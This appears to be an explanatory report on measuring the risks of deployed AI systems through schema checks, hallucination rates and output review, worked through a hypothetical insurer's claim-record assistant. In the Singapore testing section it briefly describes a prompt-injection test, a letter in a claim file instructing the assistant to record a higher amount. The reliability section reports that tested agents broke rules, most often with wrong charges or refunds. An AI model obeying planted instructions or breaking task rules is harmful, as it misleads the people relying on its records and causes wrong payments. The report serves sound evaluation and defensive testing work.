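# Measuring AI system risks through output review, schema checks and hallucination rates

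## What does it mean to measure the risk of a deployed AI system?

Organisations that act on AI outputs need to measure how often those outputs are wrong and how much the mistakes matter. Three common methods are checking automatically that an output has the required structure, measuring the rate of false or unsupported statements (usually called the hallucination rate), and having outputs reviewed by someone independent of the people who built the system. All three count faults, but a fault does harm only when somebody acts on it, so estimating risk takes further work.

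A hypothetical home insurer uses a language model assistant to turn the forms, letters and invoices in its claim files into 50,000 structured records a month. Each record has seven fields: claim number, policy number, date of loss, cause of loss (from a fixed list), amount claimed, whether anyone was hurt, and a summary of a few sentences. Claims software loads the record and queues it for a claims handler, who reads it and decides whether to pay, ask for more documents or pass the claim to an investigator. Handlers can open the full file, but on busy days they mostly don't. Relying on the record saves the insurer money, but it also means that an error in the record can cause harm.

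### Risk and error rates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk. Its section *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining them. The simplest is multiplication, so a 1-in-100 chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $50.

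The event that matters to the insurer is a wrong decision, such as paying a claim it should have refused. A faulty record only sometimes leads to one. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 50,000 records contain a fault, an error rate of 2%. Checks might stop 600 of them before a handler sees them. Of the remaining 400, handlers might notice something odd in 100 and open the file, and another 250 might have faults in details that change no decision. That leaves 50 wrong decisions, or one per thousand records. The 2% figure is an accurate measure of faulty records, but it overestimates the rate of wrong decisions by a factor of twenty.

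It also leaves out consequences. Fifty overpayments of $40 cost the insurer $2,000, while one wrongly refused claim after a house fire could leave a family without a home. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gives consequences most of the weight. Its framework for bank examiners says that a simple rules-based program with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). NIST points out that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, so an organisation with no figures can't assume that its risk is low.

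### Models and deployed systems

Published scores for language models usually describe only the model, but the insurer runs a larger system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms and found the boundary between them unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission therefore reasons that an AI agent will typically count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface.

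The difference between a model and the system built around it has mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the system's developers at fault because components around the model had elicited the obscene output.

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with its instructions, data sources, tools and checks. The insurer's system includes the text that tells the model how to fill the seven fields, the software that reads scanned letters, and every check that runs before a record reaches the queue. If the scanning software misreads a 1 as a 7, the record is wrong, but the error didn't come from the model. If someone rewrites the instructions, an error rate measured before the change may be out of date, even though the model is the same.

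*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper on testing general cognitive abilities, also favours evaluating the whole system. Developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems, and a score for the model alone would not represent how it performs with its tools. The paper acknowledges that tools make results harder to interpret, since a good result may come from the tool. The insurer wants to know whether the records are right, so this hardly matters to it until it has to repair something.

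Tests before release can also differ from measurement in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines use as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial on 500 live claims counts. NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot (2025) shows how far the two can differ. It tested applications first with scripted prompts and then with human testers in realistic settings. For one application, a meal planner, the script had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a $50 budget. NIST converted annotators' judgements of the conversations into scores out of 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

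Averaged over the five questions that annotators answered in both settings, the meal planner scored 6.3 with the script and 2.8 with human testers. The score rose from 0.7 to 2.1 for a travel planner, and from 2.3 to 2.9 for an application for discussing TV series without spoilers. Three applications and a handful of prompts are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Still, the script overstated the risk of one application and understated the risk of the other two, so no fixed correction would have made its scores accurate.

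Testing a system's outputs cannot reveal all of its effects. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reality gap" between model scores and what happens in deployment, using the example of a classroom chatbot to which teachers and students might begin to defer. The insurer's equivalent would be handlers who stop opening files altogether, which a count of faulty records would not detect.

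### Why the same file can give different records

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same file should produce the same record every time.

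In practice, a model may not give the same output each time, even with its temperature set to 0. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Traffic from other customers therefore slightly changes the probabilities the model computes for each token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then builds on a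 different token.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a variation in wording isn't necessarily an error. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. An insurer that rents a model over the internet can't make that change itself.

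With temperature above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this kind of numerical variation has a significant effect where a token's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible one near 0 or 1. A date of loss printed clearly on the claim form should therefore come out the same nearly every time, but a cause of loss that could reasonably be "storm" or "escape of water" may change between runs. Changes in the input matter too. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small, older model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, and in 57% with slightly altered prompts.

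Risk can still be measured despite these difficulties. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% in each run, although the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the requirements. A rate over many files can hold steady even when nobody can predict which file will go wrong next, so one correct record does not rule out errors on the file it came from.

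### What each instrument asks

Suppose a pipe bursts in a house on 3 March 2026 and the owner claims $4,200. According to a letter in the file, the house had been empty for ten weeks, which may limit coverage under this policy.

A schema check tests whether the record has the right form. The schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values an output must have. The insurer's schema requires the date as 2026-03-03, so if the assistant writes "3 March 2026", the check rejects the record. A human reader, or someone comparing the record's statements with the file, would accept the date as correct, but the claims software can't load the record.

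Now suppose the record is formatted perfectly, but its summary states that a plumber confirmed the burst pipe, and the file mentions no plumber. The record passes the schema check because the schema only requires the summary to be text below a certain length. A reviewer who judges the summary for clarity and completeness may also pass it, because a plumber's visit is expected after a burst pipe. A hallucination check looks for statements like this one, which are presented as fact but are false or not supported by the source. A hallucination rate is the number of such statements, or of outputs containing them, divided by a stated total.

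In the last fault, the summary gives the pipe, the date and the amount correctly but omits the ten empty weeks. The record fits the schema and every statement in it has support, yet a handler who relies on it may pay a claim the policy does not cover. In output review, a reviewer judges against a written standard whether the output is acceptable for its purpose. This catches the omission only if the standard requires a summary to mention anything that bears on cover. The reviewer should be independent, meaning someone who did not build the system and does not gain from a good result.

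The methods overlap more than these cases suggest. A reviewer with the whole file and enough time would also find the plumber. But checking each record against its file is slow, so a person can cover only a small sample, while software can run a schema check on all 50,000 records.

### Counting faults and scoring a check

Each instrument produces a fraction, the number of faults divided by the number of things that could have had one. A reviewer who finds 6 faulty records among 100 reports a rate of 6%. If the 100 records contain 800 statements, and the 6 faulty records contain 8 false ones, the same review also gives a rate of 1%. Both rates are correct, so a rate means little unless its denominator is given.

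Somebody also has to decide what counts as faulty. A reference label is the judgement an evaluator treats as correct when scoring a system or a check. For the insurer, it might be the verdict of a senior handler who has read the whole file. Such verdicts are not always available. In the ARIA pilot, NIST asked annotators whether an application had broken a rule about what it must withhold or provide. Before calibration, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The violation rate is 29% without the undecided answers and 25% with them in the denominator.

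With reference labels in hand, the insurer can score a check. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Suppose a senior handler labels 100 records and a check then runs on the same 100:

| | Faulty by reference label | Sound by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the record | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Check passes the record | 2 | 81 | 83 |
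| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The check flags 8 of the 10 faulty records, a sensitivity of 80%, and passes 81 of the 90 sound ones, a specificity of 90%. Sound records outnumber faulty ones nine to one here, so even a 10% error rate on sound records produces more false alarms than correct flags: 9 of the 17 flags are wrong. Counting every flag as a fault would give a fault rate of 17%, compared with 10% based on the labels.

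Sensitivity also depends on the kind of fault. The insurer's schema check catches 100% of dates in the wrong format and 0% of invented plumbers, so a single sensitivity figure for all faults would change with each month's mix of the two.

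## How is a metric chosen for a particular risk?

The insurer could count dozens of things about its claim records, but most would have little to do with whether it makes the right decisions. It can choose a useful metric in five steps: name the harm, name the system behaviour that leads to it, pick something observable that stands for that behaviour, fix the unit and denominator, and set a threshold before seeing any results.

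### From a harm to a threshold

In the burst pipe claim, the harm is a payment for damage the policy doesn't cover, and the behaviour behind it is leaving the ten empty weeks out of the summary. Nobody can spot this from the record alone, because a summary with a fact missing looks like the summary of a simpler claim. A reviewer has to read the file and say whether it contains a fact that limits cover and that the summary doesn't mention, and that answer is the observable.

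Suppose 2,000 of the month's 50,000 files contain such a fact, and the assistant omits it from 100 summaries. The omission rate is 0.2% of all files, but 5% of the files that contain such a fact. The 5% rate is more useful because the 0.2% rate would fall in any month with a larger share of simple claims, even if the assistant had not improved. The unit is the file rather than the missing fact because one omission is enough to cause a wrong payment.

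The threshold is the highest rate the insurer will accept. The insurer could base it on the losses it is willing to bear, or on a comparison. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests comparing an application with human performance, similar applications, the underlying model or its own previous version. If the staff who used to write the summaries left out such facts 3% of the time, 3% is a reasonable starting point. IMDA wants the threshold set before testing so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. An organisation may still revise it later, but loosening it needs a justification, such as a new safeguard later in the process.

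For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. The insurer might set one for records that say nobody was hurt when the file shows somebody was. It would collect known injury claims, run them through the assistant and require zero mistakes. IMDA concedes that an application that passes may still fail on unusual cases in use.

Here are the five steps for three harms, with invented thresholds:

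| Harm | Behaviour | Observable | Unit and denominator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays a claim the policy doesn't cover | The summary omits a fact that limits cover | A reviewer finds the fact in the file but not in the summary | Records with an omission, divided by reviewed records whose files contain such a fact | 3% |
| The insurer refuses a valid claim | The summary contains a statement that the file doesn't support | A reviewer finds no support for the statement in the file | Records with at least one such statement, divided by all reviewed records | 0.5% |
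| A family waits for money it needs for temporary housing | The assistant writes a record that the claims software can't load | The schema check rejects the record | Records rejected at the first attempt, divided by all records produced | 0.1% |

The three rates can't be meaningfully added together because their denominators differ. They also differ in how closely they track the harm. The second rate includes both invented references to plumbers, which rarely cause a refusal, and invented admissions of arson, which probably would.

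### Construct validity

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from a NIST centre that evaluates AI, describes construct validity as whether a testing procedure accurately measures the intended concept or characteristic. Its example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy at answering maths problems. A model could answer correctly without such reasoning, for instance because it saw the answers in training.

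The share of records that handlers correct can fall even when record quality hasn't improved, so it can mislead the insurer, although it costs nothing, covers every record and comes from people who know the work. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 faulty records in January and 1,000 in June. Handlers correct 500 in January, but by June they trust the assistant more, open fewer files and correct only 200. The correction rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, which looks like an improvement in quality, but 300 more faulty records go uncorrected in June than in January.

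The correction rate fails as a measure of record quality because it depends on both how many faults there are and how hard handlers look for them. It could still help measure handlers' attention. If the insurer put 100 records with known faults into the queue, and removed them before any payment went out, the share that handlers corrected would show how closely they were reading.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) suggests first deciding whether a claim is about a criterion, which is roughly something an evaluator can observe directly, or a construct, which is more abstract. The claim "99.9% of records fit the schema" is about a criterion, and a schema check measures it directly. The same check is poor evidence for the claim "99.9% of records are accurate".

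Automatic checks that are easy to run make this kind of substitution more likely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the EU and Japan. It asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude and measure each component separately, and it recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

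### Singapore's tests and hallucination metrics

The Starter Kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to override the application's safeguards). For each, IMDA describes output tests, which treat the application as a black box, and component tests, which are meant to find the part that caused a failure. To test for bias, the insurer could change only the claimant's name in a file and see whether anything else in the record changes. To test for vulnerability to adversarial prompts, it could add a letter containing an instruction for the assistant to record a higher amount.

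For hallucination and inaccuracy, the right metric depends on what the tester can compare the output with. If the correct answer is known and comes from a short list, such as the cause of loss, software can check for an exact match. Longer text needs a less strict comparison. Metrics such as ROUGE count the words or phrases that two texts share, so they give a lower score when the output has "sofa" and the expected answer has "couch". Other metrics use a language model to compare meanings. They handle paraphrase better but cost more and are harder to interpret.

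For long outputs, IMDA suggests breaking the text into short claims and calculating precision and completeness. Precision is the share of claims in the output that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims in the output divided by the number of claims in the expected output.

Suppose the expected summary for the burst pipe has four claims: the cause, the date, the amount and the ten empty weeks. The assistant's summary gives the first three correctly, omits the ten empty weeks and adds a claim about the plumber. Its precision is 75% because of the added claim, and its completeness is 75% because of the omission. Deleting the claim about the plumber would raise precision to 100% but leave completeness at 75%. Measuring only precision would then miss an omission that could lead to a wrong payment.

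IMDA reports a case study in which the testing firm Resaro checked an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts. Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values. It extracted the facts from each summary and used precision to find hallucinated content. Precision is a sensible choice for finding invented facts, but finding omitted facts also requires a measure of completeness.

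Most organisations won't have an expected summary for every file. Without one, a tester can still measure grounding, which is how well the source supports the statements in the output. Completeness is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts in the source are important. One automated method extracts key phrases from the source, such as the names of people and places, generates questions from them and tests whether a language model can answer those questions from the summary alone. It might easily miss an important fact such as "the house had been empty for ten weeks".

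IMDA also points out that a summary copied word for word from its source scores perfectly on both grounding and completeness. Such a summary would be useless to a handler with 60 claims to get through, so IMDA suggests adding a metric for conciseness, such as the length of the summary relative to the source.

The Starter Kit is less reliable on rare failures. It states in a footnote that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. If failures are independent, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

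### NIST's two drafts

IMDA lists metrics to choose from, while NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) mostly explains how to decide what to measure. NIST released the draft for comment in August. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the insurer, an Event might be a monthly review of records against their files, a Tool the form that reviewers fill in, and a Block the omission of facts that limit cover.

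*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages of the work: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". Testing starts only in the third. The first two largely overlap with the five steps above, and in the last the organisation works out what conclusions the results can support. Marks, a risk adviser, reports that the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, if the insurer rewarded its developers for a low omission rate, they could lower it by making summaries longer. To counter this, Marks reports, NIST proposes using several complementary evaluations and testing in real conditions.

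AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026, is narrower. It deals with automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that software runs and grades. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should write down what they are trying to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that thing directly or is a proxy. They should also report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time, and less well where people are part of the process. A benchmark is therefore a good way to check the date of loss but a poor way to check whether a summary misleads a busy handler.

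Neither draft appears to be final as of early December 2026. The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on March 31, and the international network's guide, published in July, still linked to the initial draft. The comment period for TEVV-Athlon closed on October 6.

### How an average hides inconsistency

Suppose two assistants each process ten files five times, and each gets 40 of the 50 records right, an accuracy of 80%. The first gets the same two files wrong every time, while the second gets each file wrong in one run out of five. If the two files the first assistant gets wrong are the handwritten ones, the insurer can send handwritten claims to staff, but the second assistant's mistakes could be in any file.

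*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first assistant scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

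Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for changes to the draft based on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested the models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve reliability metrics. They ask NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The version of the study published later in 2026 covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

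The tests involved agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, with temperature at 0 where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked agents to rate their own confidence. A language model then judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

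The twelve metrics fall into four groups. The right-hand column gives a test that the insurer could run.

| Group | What the metrics cover | A test for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | Process the same file five times |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Rename a column in the policy database |
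| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both | Ask the assistant how sure it is of the cause of loss |
| Safety (2) | How often agents keep to the rules, and how severe the violations are | Look for medical details that a summary should leave out |

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could do a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

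Recent models were much better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. However, their confidence did not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and on GAIA some of the newest models got worse at this. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which should worry an insurer.

The study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge. It is weaker evidence about how consistent a claims assistant would be, because filling in seven fields from a file is a more constrained task than browsing the web. The study also covered only one setup per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety.

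Inconsistent errors can sometimes be corrected by repeating the task, an advantage that the Princeton argument leaves out. If the second assistant's errors are independent between runs, the insurer can process each file three times and keep any answer that appears at least twice. For a yes-or-no field such as whether anyone was hurt, that raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%. It doesn't help with the first assistant, which makes the same mistake every time. A low consistency score is therefore a problem for an insurer that runs each file once, but it may also mean that extra runs would reduce errors fairly cheaply.

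### One headline number or several

A single metric is easier to act on than many. A manager has to decide whether the assistant stays in use, and the results of twelve metrics can conflict. Using many metrics also produces more false alarms. If each of twelve independent metrics has a 5% probability of crossing its threshold by chance, the probability that at least one will is 46%. With many metrics to choose from, someone who wants good news can usually find one that improved. Choosing one headline metric in advance prevents this and makes it easy to compare one month with the next.

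An average can mislead because it gives different kinds of fault equal weight. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 faulty records in March consist of 900 with format errors and 100 with omitted facts that limit cover. In April it has 400 format errors and 300 omissions. The error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.4%, but the dangerous omissions have tripled, while the schema check stops the format errors before they reach anyone.

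An average score can be misleading when a few failures do most of the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common for AI agents, with most failures benign but some catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, but they leave safety out so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters.

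Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Few insurers would consider the two equally safe. The score is only as good as its severity weights, and somebody has to justify giving a weight of 1 to exposing a customer's data and 0.25 to a minor slip.

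Separate thresholds for separate harms are better for deciding whether to keep the assistant running, with a headline rate alongside them to show the trend. Litmus, a Singapore government testing service, works similarly. IMDA reports that Litmus runs 1,600 prompts against an application and by default requires 95% of the responses to be safe. For the most serious cases, such as harmful specialised advice, a single failure calls for investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

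## What do schema checks catch, and what do they miss?

A schema check is the easiest measurement for the insurer to run, since it needs no reviewer and gives the same result every time. But many systems now generate records in a way that guarantees they fit the schema, so the share that passes can stay near 100% no matter how many records contain wrong information.

### One record through five checks

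The assistant writes its records in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside curly brackets. Here is a record for the burst pipe claim:

```
{
  "claim_number": "C-2026-018843",
  "policy_number": "H-5520917",
  "date_of_loss": "2026-03-03",
  "cause_of_loss": "escape of water",
  "amount_claimed": 42000,
  "injury": false,
  "summary": "A pipe burst on 3 March 2026 and flooded the
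    kitchen. The owner claims $42,000. The house had been
    empty for ten weeks."
}
```

The usual language for writing a schema is JSON Schema, which the JSON Schema project defines as a way to describe, validate and annotate JSON values. It covers some of the checks the insurer needs, and ordinary code has to do the rest:

| Check | A fault it would catch | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse as JSON? | A missing closing bracket | A JSON parser |
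| Are the required fields present? | No policy number | JSON Schema |
| Are types and permitted values right? | An amount of "about $4,200", or a cause that isn't on the list | JSON Schema |
| Do the fields agree with each other? | One amount in the amount field and another in the summary | Mostly extra code |
| Does each identifier exist? | A policy number that belongs to nobody | Extra code that queries the policy database |

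A program must be able to parse the output as JSON before checking it against a schema. The insurer's schema then requires the seven fields, gives each a type, lists the permitted causes and forbids extra fields. Small choices in a schema affect which errors it catches. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) uses a schema for calendar entries that accepts the impossible date 2026-99-99, because it defines a date as any four digits, two digits and two digits separated by hyphens.

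JSON Schema can enforce only some relationships between fields. It can express fixed conditions, such as a minimum length for the summary when the cause is "other", but it can't require the amount in the summary to equal the amount in its own field. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard, *JSON Schema* (2026), presents this limit as a design choice that keeps validation quick and simple, because validation doesn't query data elsewhere in the record or outside it. The insurer needs a few lines of code to compare the two amounts and to check that the policy was in force on the date of loss.

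The record above passes all five checks. The policy exists, the cause is on the list, and the two amounts match. But the owner claimed $4,200, and the record has $42,000. An upper limit on the amount wouldn't catch the error, since $42,000 is an ordinary sum for a flooded house. A check that flags any record whose amount doesn't appear in the file would catch it, but would miss an amount copied from the wrong line of an invoice.

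### Constrained decoding, token by token

The insurer could instruct the model to return JSON, check each output and reject any that doesn't match the schema. Many model providers also offer constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that violates the schema.

As the model writes, the decoding software tracks the output's position in the schema. Before each token, it works out which tokens the schema allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the new probability of a permitted token as P/Z, where P is its original probability and Z is the total original probability of all the permitted tokens.

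Suppose the assistant has just opened the quotation marks for the cause of loss, and the permitted causes are escape of water, storm, fire and theft. With invented probabilities, Z is 0.40:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| burst | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| escape | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| storm | 0.05 | Yes | 0.125 |
| fire | 0.03 | Yes | 0.075 |
| theft | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |
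| all others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

If the software picks "escape", the mask permits only "of water" and a closing quotation mark. The mask is useful here because it rules out "burst pipe", a correct description that the claims software couldn't load.

Constrained decoding can also introduce errors, because it checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose the model starts to write the amount claimed as 4,200. In JSON, a comma after a number ends the field, so the software allows the comma and then forces the model to start the next field. The resulting record passes the schema check but lists the amount as $4 instead of $4,200.

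In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four of the models broke the schema on one to three tasks each without constrained decoding, and none did with it. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", when unconstrained, and as correct numbers when constrained. But the constraints couldn't supply a missing step. On a task that needed a web search and an email, the smallest model wrote only the search, which the schema accepted. Another model wrote both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

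Under constrained decoding, a 100% validity rate mainly reflects the decoding software, because an assistant that filled in every field at random would score the same.

A figure below 100% is still worth investigating because it usually means that something in the system has failed. The output may have hit a length limit, or the software may not enforce the whole schema. The company dottxt tested its own engine, dotjson, against the open-source XGrammar. Its *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) lists 59 features of JSON Schema, of which XGrammar fully supported 27 and got 31 wrong in at least one test. dotjson fully supported 43 and got 1 wrong, and it didn't support most of the rest. A vendor's test of its rival deserves some suspicion, but it's easy to check the claim by running an ordinary validator on the finished records.

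### First-pass validity, retries and repairs

Many systems fix invalid records before anyone counts them. Suppose the insurer doesn't use constrained decoding, and 49,000 of the month's 50,000 files produce a valid record at the first attempt. Software repairs another 600, for instance by deleting a stray comma. The system sends the other 400 files back to the model, which produces valid records for 390 of them, and the last 10 go to staff. The final validity rate is 99.98%, which doesn't show that 1,000 files failed at the first attempt.

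First-pass validity, here 98%, is the share of files whose first output fits the schema before any fix. It is the most useful of these figures because it includes failures that later fixes would hide. A drop from 98% to 94% within a week could mean that the provider has changed the model or that the model handles a new claim form poorly.

The repair rate, here 1.2%, is the share of files whose output the software edits to fit the schema. Some repairs are harmless, but others are guesses about what a value means. On a Spanish invoice, "4.200" means four thousand two hundred, but a repair script that assumes US number formats may change it to $4.20. The insurer should keep the original text of every repaired record and have someone read a sample.

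The retry rate is the share of files that go back to the model, here 0.8%. It measures cost and delay and helps identify difficult files. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a comparison of formats for structured data, reports accuracy on the first attempt and at the end. For plain JSON, accuracy on lists of users was 94.8% both times, while accuracy on records describing companies rose from 18.6% to 43.8%. The final figure for the company records doesn't show how poor the first attempts were.

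The $42,000 record would not change any of these rates. Ray observes that retries help with invalid JSON but do not fix answers that are valid but wrong.

Constrained decoding pushes first-pass validity towards 100% as well, so the insurer loses an early warning. The insurer can recover some of that warning by running a few hundred files a month without the constraint. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also record Z. In the table above, Z was 0.40, so 60% of the model's probability lay on text that the schema forbids. A low Z for the cause of loss on many files might mean that the list of causes lacks a category that claimants need.

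### How often valid outputs are wrong

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, built a test in which a model turns a restaurant customer's request into a structured order. It has 300 requests and a menu of seven items, and a program knows the correct order for each request. Li ran four open models at temperature 0, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it. With enforcement, every order fitted the schema:

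| Model | Fits the schema | Completely right | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

"Wrongly accepted" means the model accepted an order it should not have, such as one containing an allergen the customer had ruled out. One customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on the fries. Qwen3 accepted the order with the cheese sauce and returned valid JSON.

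GPT-OSS 120B's output fitted the schema every time, with or without enforcement. The model got 81.3% of the orders right with enforcement and 83.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The 19% error rate with enforcement is less alarming than it sounds because Li's strict scoring counts leaving out a default size as a failure. With enforcement, the model never accepted an order it should have stopped. The last column of the table is more useful for estimating risk than the one before it.

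Gemma's 2% is striking, but few insurers would give claims to a model that small. Li cautions that the rates are not estimates for any real restaurant. Still, the experiment shows that four systems with identical schema validity can differ enormously in how often they are right.

A second experiment concerns tool calls, in which a model asks software to run a function with particular inputs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with and without a schema constraint. Two of them already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. For the third, Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

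Verma interprets the results to mean that the constraint rescued calls that were already right in substance. But if a call has to be valid to count as correct, the same figures also show that valid but wrong calls rose from 32.5% of the total before the constraint to 42.5% after it. Software would have rejected these additional calls as malformed without the constraint, but would run them with it.

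"Wrong-valid-schema rate" is Ray's term for the share of records that fit the schema but contain a wrong value. Ray recommends tracking it alongside validity. Calculating it requires reference labels. If a senior handler finds 4 such records among 100, the insurer's rate is 4%.

#### The strongest models

The models in those two experiments are small or well behind the best. The main evidence on stronger models comes from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 5,324 tests gives a model a source text, a question and a schema, and scores the answer field by field. Most of the texts are Wikipedia passages, and the rest are transcripts of scanned documents and meetings.

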